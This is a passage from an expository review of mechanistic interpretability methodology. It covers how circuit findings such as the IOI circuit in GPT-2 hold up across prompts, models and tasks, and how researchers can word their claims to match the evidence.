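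Within a single task, the method worked less well. For the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer, it put at least 87% of prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance, but Rai and colleagues had set the number of groups. The resulting circuits clearly divided the variants in four of the seven cases, while circuits from random groups showed a division in two cases. For the remaining 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. The edge scores are also estimated from gradients, so errors in them could produce misleading groups.

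Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares subtasks without deciding which edges belong to a circuit. Sun gives every edge a score for how much ablating it changes performance, ranks the edges, and correlates the rankings from different subtasks. A model is stable on a task if

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

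where $S$ is a way of dividing the task into subtasks, $c_s$ is the set of edge scores for subtask $s$, $K$ is the rank correlation and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. Common subtasks count for more than rare ones, so a rare subtask with a very different circuit hardly changes the result. This is the same weakness that an average over prompts has.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 64 addition subtasks, one for each pairing of number lengths from one to eight digits. Grouping the subtasks at a correlation threshold of 0.6 gave about five families, one of which contained sums of two numbers with the same length. At a threshold of 0.4 all the subtasks formed one family, and at a threshold close to 1 each subtask formed its own. Whether the model has "an addition circuit" therefore depends partly on the threshold.

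The families corresponded to differences in behaviour. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second, and for some lengths, swapping the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model doesn't treat addition as commutative, and the accuracy figures alone support that conclusion. Unstable circuits are correlated with errors, but Sun describes a causal link only as a possibility.

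### Making the tests part of the claim

Asiaee proposes that researchers state which prompts and interventions a score averages over. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, every claim has the form

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one test. The claim is then an estimand with its prompts and interventions written out.

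One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much a result can depend on the interventions used. It compared a small image classifier with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of those units' values, in both networks, with values from another image and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 69% when the chance was 50%. A report that the reduced version is "99% faithful" would therefore be true only when few units are swapped.

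The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the interval contains the true mean score for the declared prompts and interventions. Because no score can exceed 1, a certified mean of 0.95 also implies that at most 10% of tests score 0.5 or below, as in the opening example. The certificate doesn't identify those tests, and a certificate for ordinary IOI prompts doesn't extend to DoubleIO prompts.

A certificate also doesn't settle whether the circuit is the right explanation. On IOI, restoring three Name Mover heads recovered 96% of the clean behaviour and restoring 13 heads recovered 97%, so both passed the 95% threshold. But denoising needs only a cross-section of the circuit, so the first result doesn't mean that three heads do the whole task. Asiaee similarly says that the method addresses how to estimate a quantity from limited data, not whether that quantity captures the causal structure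 of interest.

Researchers can also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. This doesn't change the claim as long as they reweight the results. If they try one kind of intervention three times as often as it occurs in $\Pi$, each of those results counts for a third. This approach did not clearly reduce the number of tests Asiaee needed. Ruling out a fidelity of 70% or more took a median of 118 tests when earlier failures guided the sampling and 88 when the sampling was random. Guided sampling might still be useful for collecting examples of failure, which an average doesn't provide.

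### From one model to another

Nainani and colleagues found evidence that the heads of the IOI circuit carried over to new prompts but the algorithm did not. Between models, a list of heads is less likely to carry over than an algorithm. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even if someone retrained GPT-2 small on the same text from different random starting weights, we would have no reason to expect a Name Mover at head 9.6.

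In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit. In Trott's view, the components must at least have the same function. The circuits can also be alike or different in when their components appear during training, which layers they are in, how they connect to other components, and what weights they have.

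As a test case, Trott chose 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, as the Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit do. Trott used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained on the same data from different random seeds. Trott ran each version on English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

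In all four sizes, strong 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the versions together accounted for 95% of the variation in the strength of each version's best 1-back head. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became stronger. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, the strongest 1-back heads tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

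So the type of head and its timing carried over, but its exact position often didn't. Trott measured only attention patterns, though, and a head that attends to the previous token may have no effect on the output. These results concern a simple behaviour in small, closely related models, and don't show that a whole algorithm carries over.

For larger circuits, Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several, including one for subject–verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models and found that they developed similarly in models of different sizes. This supports a claim about when circuits form across one family of models. Similar timing would not by itself show that the models use the same algorithm, because two different algorithms could become useful at the same stage of training.

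A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, just as a claim about IOI needs a sample of prompts. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes, and that few come with multiple seeds or training checkpoints. To extend the IOI claim to another model, researchers would have to find heads that meet the functional definition of a Name Mover, wherever they are in that model, and repeat the patching experiments on them.

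## Whether the claim holds across tasks

A study of one task leaves open whether removing the circuit damages performance on that task clearly more than on others (specificity), and whether a component does the same job in several tasks (generality). Finding a Name Mover in a second model would show that the IOI mechanism recurs, but not what the head does on other tasks.

Evidence that the Name Movers copy words of many kinds can count against the claim that they belong to a mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI). Suppose a researcher ablates these heads and the model also stops answering questions about the colour of an object mentioned earlier. This result supports the first claim and weakens the second. If the model still answered the colour questions, the result would weaken the first claim and support the second.

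The tier scheme in Mechanistic Validity rewards both specificity and generality across tasks. According to its *Verdict Tier 3* page, a claim drops to the second tier if specificity fails. Mechanistic Validity also credits successor heads for working across several domains. These standards are compatible if the claim names a function instead of a task. For example, successor heads should matter for tasks that involve an ordered sequence and not for tasks that don't.

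A good test needs both copying tasks and tasks that don't involve copying. If ablating a head hurts performance on IOI and other copying tasks but not on the rest, the head is probably a general copier. If it hurts performance on every task, the head may be a bottleneck. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* explains that every computation routed through a bottleneck needs it, even though the bottleneck doesn't implement any of them in particular.

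### Two circuits that pass the same test

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 90% of the answers right on each of two tasks, and each task has its own circuit. A researcher ablates each task's circuit, then a matched random set of components, then the circuits of several other tasks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls after each ablation.

| Ablated | Points lost on the first task | Points lost on the second task |
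|---|---|---|
| The task's own circuit | 40 | 40 |
| A matched random set | 10 | 10 |
| Other tasks' circuits, on average | 39 | 5 |

Both circuits pass the within-task test because each does much more damage than the random set, but only the second is specific to its task. Almost any circuit would have done as much damage on the first task as the one found for it, so the 40 points of damage are weak evidence about how the model does that task in particular.

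This comparison tests different circuits on one task, and testing one circuit on different tasks can give a different answer. Ablating the second task's circuit might also lower performance on a third task by 40 points, even though ablating the third task's circuit lowers performance on the second by only 5. It is therefore best to report each circuit's effect on every task.

### The experiment of Li and Subramani

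Li and Subramani ran this comparison on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

They searched for circuits with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which resembles attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes back through the network. They applied both methods to components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and separately to individual MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

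For each of 1,000 prompts from a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S_P$, contains the units that appear in at least a proportion $P$ of the prompt circuits, which was 50% in the main results. Reuse is the share of an average prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

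They then set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. Let $\text{acc}(S)$ be the accuracy after ablating the set $S$, and let $R$ be a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the extra damage done by ablating the circuit, as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S_P)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

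In the example above it is (80 − 50)/90 = 0.33 for both tasks. The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the other tasks' circuits:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks and $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of points lost on task $A$ when the researchers ablate task $B$'s circuit. The gap is 1 for the first task in the example and 35 for the second. The direction of the comparison can change the gap for a single task but not the average over all six, because both directions average the same 30 cross-task results.

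| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits were consistent across prompts, but ablating a task's own circuit did barely more damage than ablating another task's. That difference in damage was 5.4 points for RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

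Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of what the search found on a typical prompt. A neuron circuit may therefore describe very little of how the model handles any one example.

IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani's follow-up on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the second ablation also removed many more features, at least a thousand per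 prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

### Overlap and the shared core

Overlap between circuits (the units in both divided by the units in either) explains much of this pattern. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and in Gemma 2 its circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method changed a circuit more than changing the task did.

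Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two halves of ARC, where the overlap was between 0.35 and 0.56.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to one task, using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition, and ablating the exclusive parts mostly damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. Ablating the components exclusive to addition, however, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component circuit can therefore contain a specific part even if the whole circuit isn't specific.

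### Circuits made of MLP blocks

Zero ablation does not seem to cause the small component gaps, because mean ablation gave similar ones. Accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

The number of MLP blocks in the circuits is a more serious limit. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so heavy overlap was unavoidable once the search had selected MLP blocks. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is also unlikely to do any task well. If two ablations both bring accuracy close to its minimum, their accuracies will be nearly equal however different the circuits are.

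The other models have more heads in their circuits but the same problem. On an average addition prompt, the EAP-IG circuit included all 28 MLP blocks of the Llama models and 35 of the 36 in Qwen3. This also affects the necessity scores. The random set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but there weren't enough left outside the circuit. This mismatch could account for part of the circuit's apparent advantage over the random set.

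Differences are more likely to appear between smaller circuits. When Li and Subramani kept the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

The experiment also doesn't cover circuits that researchers built by hand. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains only attention heads, while Li and Subramani used an automated search to find IOI circuits in other models, and those contained many MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's result is a good reason to test the older circuit for specificity, but it isn't evidence that the circuit would fail the test.

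They compared sets of components, not connections, so their test would not detect a difference if two tasks used all the same heads and MLP blocks but connected them differently. They also acknowledge that they studied only models of up to 4 billion parameters and no tasks that require several steps or longer answers.

### Heads shared by IOI and Colored Objects

The best-known evidence for generality comes from an older paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt in this task begins with one solved example to show that the answer should be a colour. The prompt might then list a green cup, a red ball and a black pen, and ask for the colour of the ball.

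"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects. It uses GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects. The paper first reproduces the IOI circuit in the larger model, then applies the same kind of path patching to Colored Objects. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

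The tasks look different but need similar steps. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word (a name in IOI, the object in Colored Objects), and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ between these steps. In IOI, three inhibition heads, the counterparts of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, make the movers less likely to copy the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, pass the movers information about which object the question is about. Blocking these heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

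High overlap would mean little if every pair of tasks had it, so Merullo and colleagues examined two more tasks. Of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit, 3 were also in the IOI circuit and 4 in the Colored Objects circuit. Of the 16 components in the circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 were in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. All four were mover heads, which fits the idea that movers copy many kinds of information. Li and Subramani object that work of this kind can't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The two comparisons partly answer this objection, but ablating the 25 shared heads and testing the model on unrelated tasks would answer it more directly.

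### Repairing the second task

GPT-2 medium always answered a Colored Objects question with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active and spread their attention over all the colours, which slightly harmed performance. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads work as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should correct the model's errors. They forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend equally to the two wrong colours.

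| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes. But the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Making a negative mover attend to wrong answers lowers their logits, which would probably improve accuracy on many tasks.

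The mover heads' response is more informative. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The movers should respond this way if the inhibition heads affect them as they do in IOI. Across all the unaltered heads, the change in a head's contribution had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its original importance in path patching.

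The inhibition heads can perform their IOI function in the second task, but they don't do so usefully in the unmodified model. The claim for the mover heads is stronger because they already copy the answer in both tasks without intervention. One could test the inhibition result further by forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours and checking whether the mover heads respond in the same way.

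The overlap shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on IOI with the ten for Colored Objects. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved the same way on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A head's behaviour may thus carry over to a task for which the model relies mainly on other heads. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that the circuit generalises beyond the tasks they studied.

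### Later tests of transfer

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, compared circuits for eight tasks in a larger model, Vicuna-33B, to look for shared attention heads. The tasks require the model to combine relations, for example by working out that Mary has an animal because she has a dog. The team found some heads that were active for true statements and others that were active for false ones.

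They then found the corresponding heads in Vicuna models of three sizes and intervened on them in three of the tasks. They activated the True heads and disabled the False heads when the right answer was "yes", and did the reverse when it was "no". Accuracy rose by 17%, 14% and 6% in the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter models. This shows that the heads can control the answer, but here too the researchers supplied the right answer through the intervention. All three tasks were among the eight they had used to find the heads.

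Ni and colleagues also tested four of these heads on two outside datasets of true and false statements. A classifier given only the activations of those four heads reached 87% and 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The heads therefore carry relevant information on new material, but Ni and colleagues did not intervene on the heads with these datasets to test whether the model uses that information.

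*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a stricter test. A set of heads was selected on a task with symbolic evidence, then tested unchanged by intervention on a task with evidence in ordinary language. The set had positive effects there, which supports partial reuse. But both tasks ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might help produce the answer instead of weighing the evidence. A third task with yes-or-no answers but no evidence to weigh would help separate these explanations. Li and Subramani's results have the same problem. Under RelP, the circuits for CopyColors and the two ARC tasks had overlaps between 0.46 and 0.86, but all three tasks are multiple choice.

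Finding some of the same heads on two tasks doesn't show that those heads have the same effect on both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal made a model's output resemble that of people with a particular language disorder, searching separately on two tasks called Cinderella and sandwich. In seven of nine pairs, the sets for the two tasks shared heads, and in most of the pairs tested the overlap was greater than chance. But removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task, and only one of the 18 full sets produced it on both.

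Comparing circuits only by their overlap can also miss a similarity between them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared formal tasks, which depend on grammar and vocabulary, with functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as reasoning. Circuits for different formal tasks did not overlap especially much, but when run alone, these circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The copying circuits of Makou and colleagues are a similar case within a single task.

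### Which tasks to compare

Whether a circuit looks specific to a task depends on the other tasks in the comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models and grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% but tasks in the other groups by less than 0.5%. The neurons were therefore specific to language but not to a single language task, which a researcher could have missed by comparing a grammar task only with arithmetic or only with other grammar tasks.

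*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar division between language and arithmetic. The circuits remained largely separate even when the language task was to parse sentences about as complex in structure as the arithmetic expressions. Because both tasks involve parsing, this separation is more surprising than it would be if the tasks differed in operation as well as subject matter.

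*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a mapping trained to turn circuits in one model into circuits in another, for example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one. A mapping trained on one task often worked for others, and sometimes worked better on another task than on the one it was trained on. This suggests that the correspondence between the two models' components holds across tasks, but it doesn't show that one circuit performs several tasks inside either model.

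### What each outcome allows a researcher to say

The table uses IOI as the original task. Each wording assumes that the researcher also states the model, the prompts and the kind of ablation.

| Outcome | Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Experiments on IOI only | "These heads contribute to IOI. We have not tested their effect on other tasks." |
| Specific | Removing the heads damages IOI clearly more than the other tasks tested | "These heads matter more for IOI than for the following tasks." |
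| Shared, same function | The heads contribute to both tasks and pass the same test of function in each | "These heads copy the answer in both IOI and Colored Objects." |
| Shared, different function | The heads contribute to both tasks, but tests of function show different jobs | "These heads contribute to both tasks in different ways." |
| General bottleneck | Removing the components damages related and unrelated tasks about equally | "The model needs these components for every task we tested. We have no evidence that they do anything particular to IOI." |

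Finding the same heads in two circuits does not by itself justify any of the last four wordings. The researcher can say that the circuits share those heads, but choosing between the two "shared" rows requires a test of function, such as the controls used to check a function label on a single task.

The mover heads in GPT-2 medium fit the third row, at least for IOI and Colored Objects. The EAP-IG component circuits of Li and Subramani come closest to the last row, because removing any one of them damaged most tasks about equally. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small remains in the first row.

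Readers can easily mistake an untested claim for a refuted one, especially when similar circuits have done badly. To refute specificity, a researcher has to remove the circuit in question and find that performance on unrelated tasks falls about as much as on its own task, using a test sensitive enough to detect a difference. Makou and colleagues report how sensitive their transfer test was when it gave a negative result. Depending on the model, the smallest accuracy advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, so they could not rule out smaller ones.

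Even clear evidence that a circuit is not specific to one task refutes only part of a claim about it. If the 26 heads mattered just as much for ten other tasks, they would still contribute to IOI, and the path patching results would still hold. But the researchers could no longer describe the heads as a mechanism for IOI in particular.

### Reuse in an efficient model

One can object that specificity is the wrong thing to ask for, because a model has limited capacity and training should favour one copying head that serves many tasks over a separate head for each. Li and Subramani suggest that reusable parts could help models generalise, and that the shared core would then be worth studying in itself. They cite two findings that fit this view. Lan and colleagues (2024) found a common sub-circuit for related sequence-continuation tasks, and Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that circuits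 for simple string edits can be combined to perform more complex ones.

A shared circuit isn't defective, as the objection says, but the sharing changes what the researcher has discovered. If a head copies words in many tasks, the evidence supports a claim about copying, and IOI is one of the tasks that use it. Whatever distinguishes IOI from the other tasks must then lie elsewhere, perhaps in the connections between heads or in the signals they send.

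Efficiency also predicts that tasks needing the same operation should share the components that perform it, while other tasks should share fewer. The results of Merullo and colleagues fit this prediction, with high overlap between two selection tasks and little overlap with Greater-Than. The identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in Gemma 2 are harder to explain this way, because the tasks have little in common. These circuits probably consist of parts the model needs for almost everything.

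To tell a reusable operation from general infrastructure, researchers need to look at what the shared components do. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse. Of the three heads, one gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that aren't retrieving anything. Another gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI, so it might select relevant words in both. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this, but path patching the head in each task could show whether its signal contributes to the answer.

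Editing components to change one behaviour may also damage other tasks that use them, whether the components perform a reusable operation or are just infrastructure. Li and Subramani raise this concern about methods that alter whole weight matrices. They think it applies less to interventions on particular directions in the activations, which can leave the rest of a shared component unchanged.

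## Wording a claim to fit its evidence

A researcher who has tested a circuit on only one task can describe it accurately by naming that task and avoiding words that imply more than the test showed. Two audits from 2026 examined how closely the claims in published papers match their evidence. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, and Lin and Liu checked whether papers stated the assumptions that would justify their causal claims.

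### Claims that go further than their methods

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each twice on Pearl's ladder, once for its method and once for its wording. The table gives some of the methods and phrases on their lists. Steering, in the second row, means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, inspecting attention patterns | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
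| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, uniqueness proofs | "encodes", "computes", "performs", "stores", "is responsible for", "THE circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

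The gap is 3 − 2 = 1 when a paper patches a head and claims that the head "performs" a function, and 2 when it trains a probe and claims that the model "encodes" a concept.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between claim and evidence, usually of one rung. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason. Circuit discovery papers had the highest rate, averaging 64% of claims per paper, compared with 35% for papers on practical applications.

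Some of these gaps come from conventional wording. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit that the authors found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims whose gap depended only on such wording, the rate fell to 47.0%. Other gaps come from the lists themselves. The lists put "responsible for" on the third rung, but Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for" a behaviour, so anyone who finds a circuit by patching and repeats that definition has a gap. The lists also put "encodes" on the third rung, but a checklist in the same appendix treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that used the word would have a gap of two rungs according to the lists and none according to the checklist.

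The audit's ratings can also miss overstated claims, because the ladder has no rung for the range of prompts or tasks. For example, "Ablating these heads lowers accuracy on IOI" matches its method even if the researchers tried only one sentence template.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and rated them under human supervision. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the ratings from a fixed prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording score fell below the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording rating on only 34% of claims.

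The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims with the fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in its first round. The published confidence interval of 44% to 63% reflects only the choice of papers, so the real uncertainty is larger. The models may also share biases, since they all learned from text that includes interpretability papers.

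Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not whether the finding is true, and they counted hedged phrases such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. One of the papers used to calibrate the ratings had a gap because it described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

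### Assumptions that papers leave out

A patching result supports a claim about a circuit only under certain conditions, of which Lin and Liu list three: the circuit contains every pathway that matters, the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally unused, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. In their first audit of ten papers, six discussed such assumptions in part and four did not state them at all. Five papers offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three separated the two only partly. The two papers that did separate them were critiques of existing methods.

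Lin and Liu propose a rule modelled on econometrics, where researchers normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. A paper would have to:

1. state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or state what finding would count against it;
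5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The audits are weak support for this rule. For the first, Lin and Liu chose ten papers deliberately, not at random, and one person coded them. For the second, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details, and found none with a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu treat this as their most secure result, but it was almost guaranteed, because nobody can tell from an abstract whether the body of a paper contains such a section.

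Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers in the second audit that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. Agreement between the two coders on whether a paper stated its assumptions was low (Cohen's kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that this supports their rule, because clear statements would be easy to code, but judging assumptions from abstracts could equally explain it.

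Some of their descriptions of other papers are also wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads, but the circuit has 26, and finding it involved path-patching every head in the model. They also write that Wang and colleagues never considered parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues explained their completeness criterion with an example of two parallel circuits, discovered the Backup heads, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test.

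Lin and Liu then present Makelov and colleagues as identifying a failure in this kind of claim. But Makelov and colleagues studied patches to particular directions, not the whole-head patches behind the IOI circuit, and relied on the IOI analysis for their successful example. Lin and Liu also attribute to them the assumption that a patched subspace is the only cause of the effect, but Makelov and colleagues argue against that assumption.

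Lin and Liu describe work on sparse autoencoders more faithfully. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) does report that the autoencoders' features are neither complete nor indivisible. It also says that autoencoders may still be useful tools, but Lin and Liu leave this out when they conclude that nobody is justified in attributing behaviour to individual features.

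Lin and Liu acknowledge that the rule doesn't depend on the audits. Its main weakness is that when evidence already counts against an assumption, listing the assumption is not enough, and the claim itself has to change. In their own example, they suggest that the IOI paper should have listed the assumption that its circuit contains every pathway for the task, but the failed completeness test had already counted against that assumption.

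### A procedure for cutting a claim down

The procedure below takes several entries from the checklist of Joshi and colleagues and adds a control and a list of tasks.

1. Write the claim as you would like to publish it.
2. Fill in the model, the prompts, the intervention, the metric and the control.
3. Name the strongest rival explanation of the same results, and a test that would tell it apart from yours.
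4. List every task on which you measured the effect, including those on which you found none.
5. Go through the claim word by word and cut or replace whatever no entry supports.

The entries in step 2 have to be exact. For a patching experiment, the prompts entry should include the corrupted prompts, because Sheng and Fu point out that in IOI, swapping the two names and changing the sentence template can make different heads look necessary. The intervention entry should specify whether the researchers removed the circuit or everything else. Mechanistic Validity wrongly describes 87% as the drop in logit difference after ablating the IOI circuit. That figure is the share of the logit difference the circuit retains when the researchers ablate the other heads.

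Suppose a researcher studies how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys probably". The researcher replaces the outputs of four attention heads with their outputs on a phrase whose noun is singular instead of plural, or vice versa, and accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. When the researcher does the same to random sets of four heads from the same layers, accuracy falls to 93%. The researcher's draft claim is "These four heads are the mechanism language models use to track the subject of a sentence."

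Every test phrase contained only one noun, so a strong rival explanation is that the heads carry the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Testing "The keys to the cabinet probably" would distinguish the two explanations, but the researcher hasn't done so. The researcher therefore has to cut "track the subject" from the draft, along with "language models", because the experiment used only one, and "the mechanism", because nobody looked for other circuits or tested what the heads compute. That leaves the claim "Four heads in this model affect its choice between 'is' and 'are' in phrases with one noun." This is shorter than the draft, so it would fit in an abstract. The text can then give the numbers, describe the control and state that the researcher tested no other task.

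The next table can be used for step 5.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "affects", "contributes to" | An intervention that does more than a matched control |
| "needs", "is necessary for" | Removing the component damages the behaviour, with the replacement value stated |
| "is enough for" | The behaviour survives when the rest of the model is ablated |
| "sends", "feeds into" | An intervention on the connection itself |
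| "detects", "moves", "stores" | A test of function, with a control that removes only the claimed variable |
| "the circuit", "the mechanism" | A search for rivals, and removal of the candidates separately and together |
| "specific to this task" | Clearly less damage on other tasks, including related ones |
| "always", "never" | A proof, or a test of every case in the stated range |
| "language models" | The same tests on a varied set of models |

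The word "never" is hard to justify from a sample of inputs, but it can be accurate for a toy network with 14,400 possible inputs, because someone can run them all.

### Three wordings of the IOI claim

A narrow wording of the IOI claim is: "On prompts from 15 templates in which one of two names repeats, GPT-2 small keeps an average of 87% of its logit difference when we replace the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name prompts. The circuit has 26 heads, each at stated token positions, and we leave the MLP blocks intact."

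The evidence supports this claim. Wang and colleagues measured exactly this quantity, and the circuit later beat most random circuits on faithfulness. Other kinds of ablation give very different scores, but these don't contradict the claim because it names the ablation used. The claim still covers only an average over generated prompts. Researchers could strengthen it by collecting sentences of the same kind from ordinary text and reporting how often the circuit and the full model rank the same name higher.

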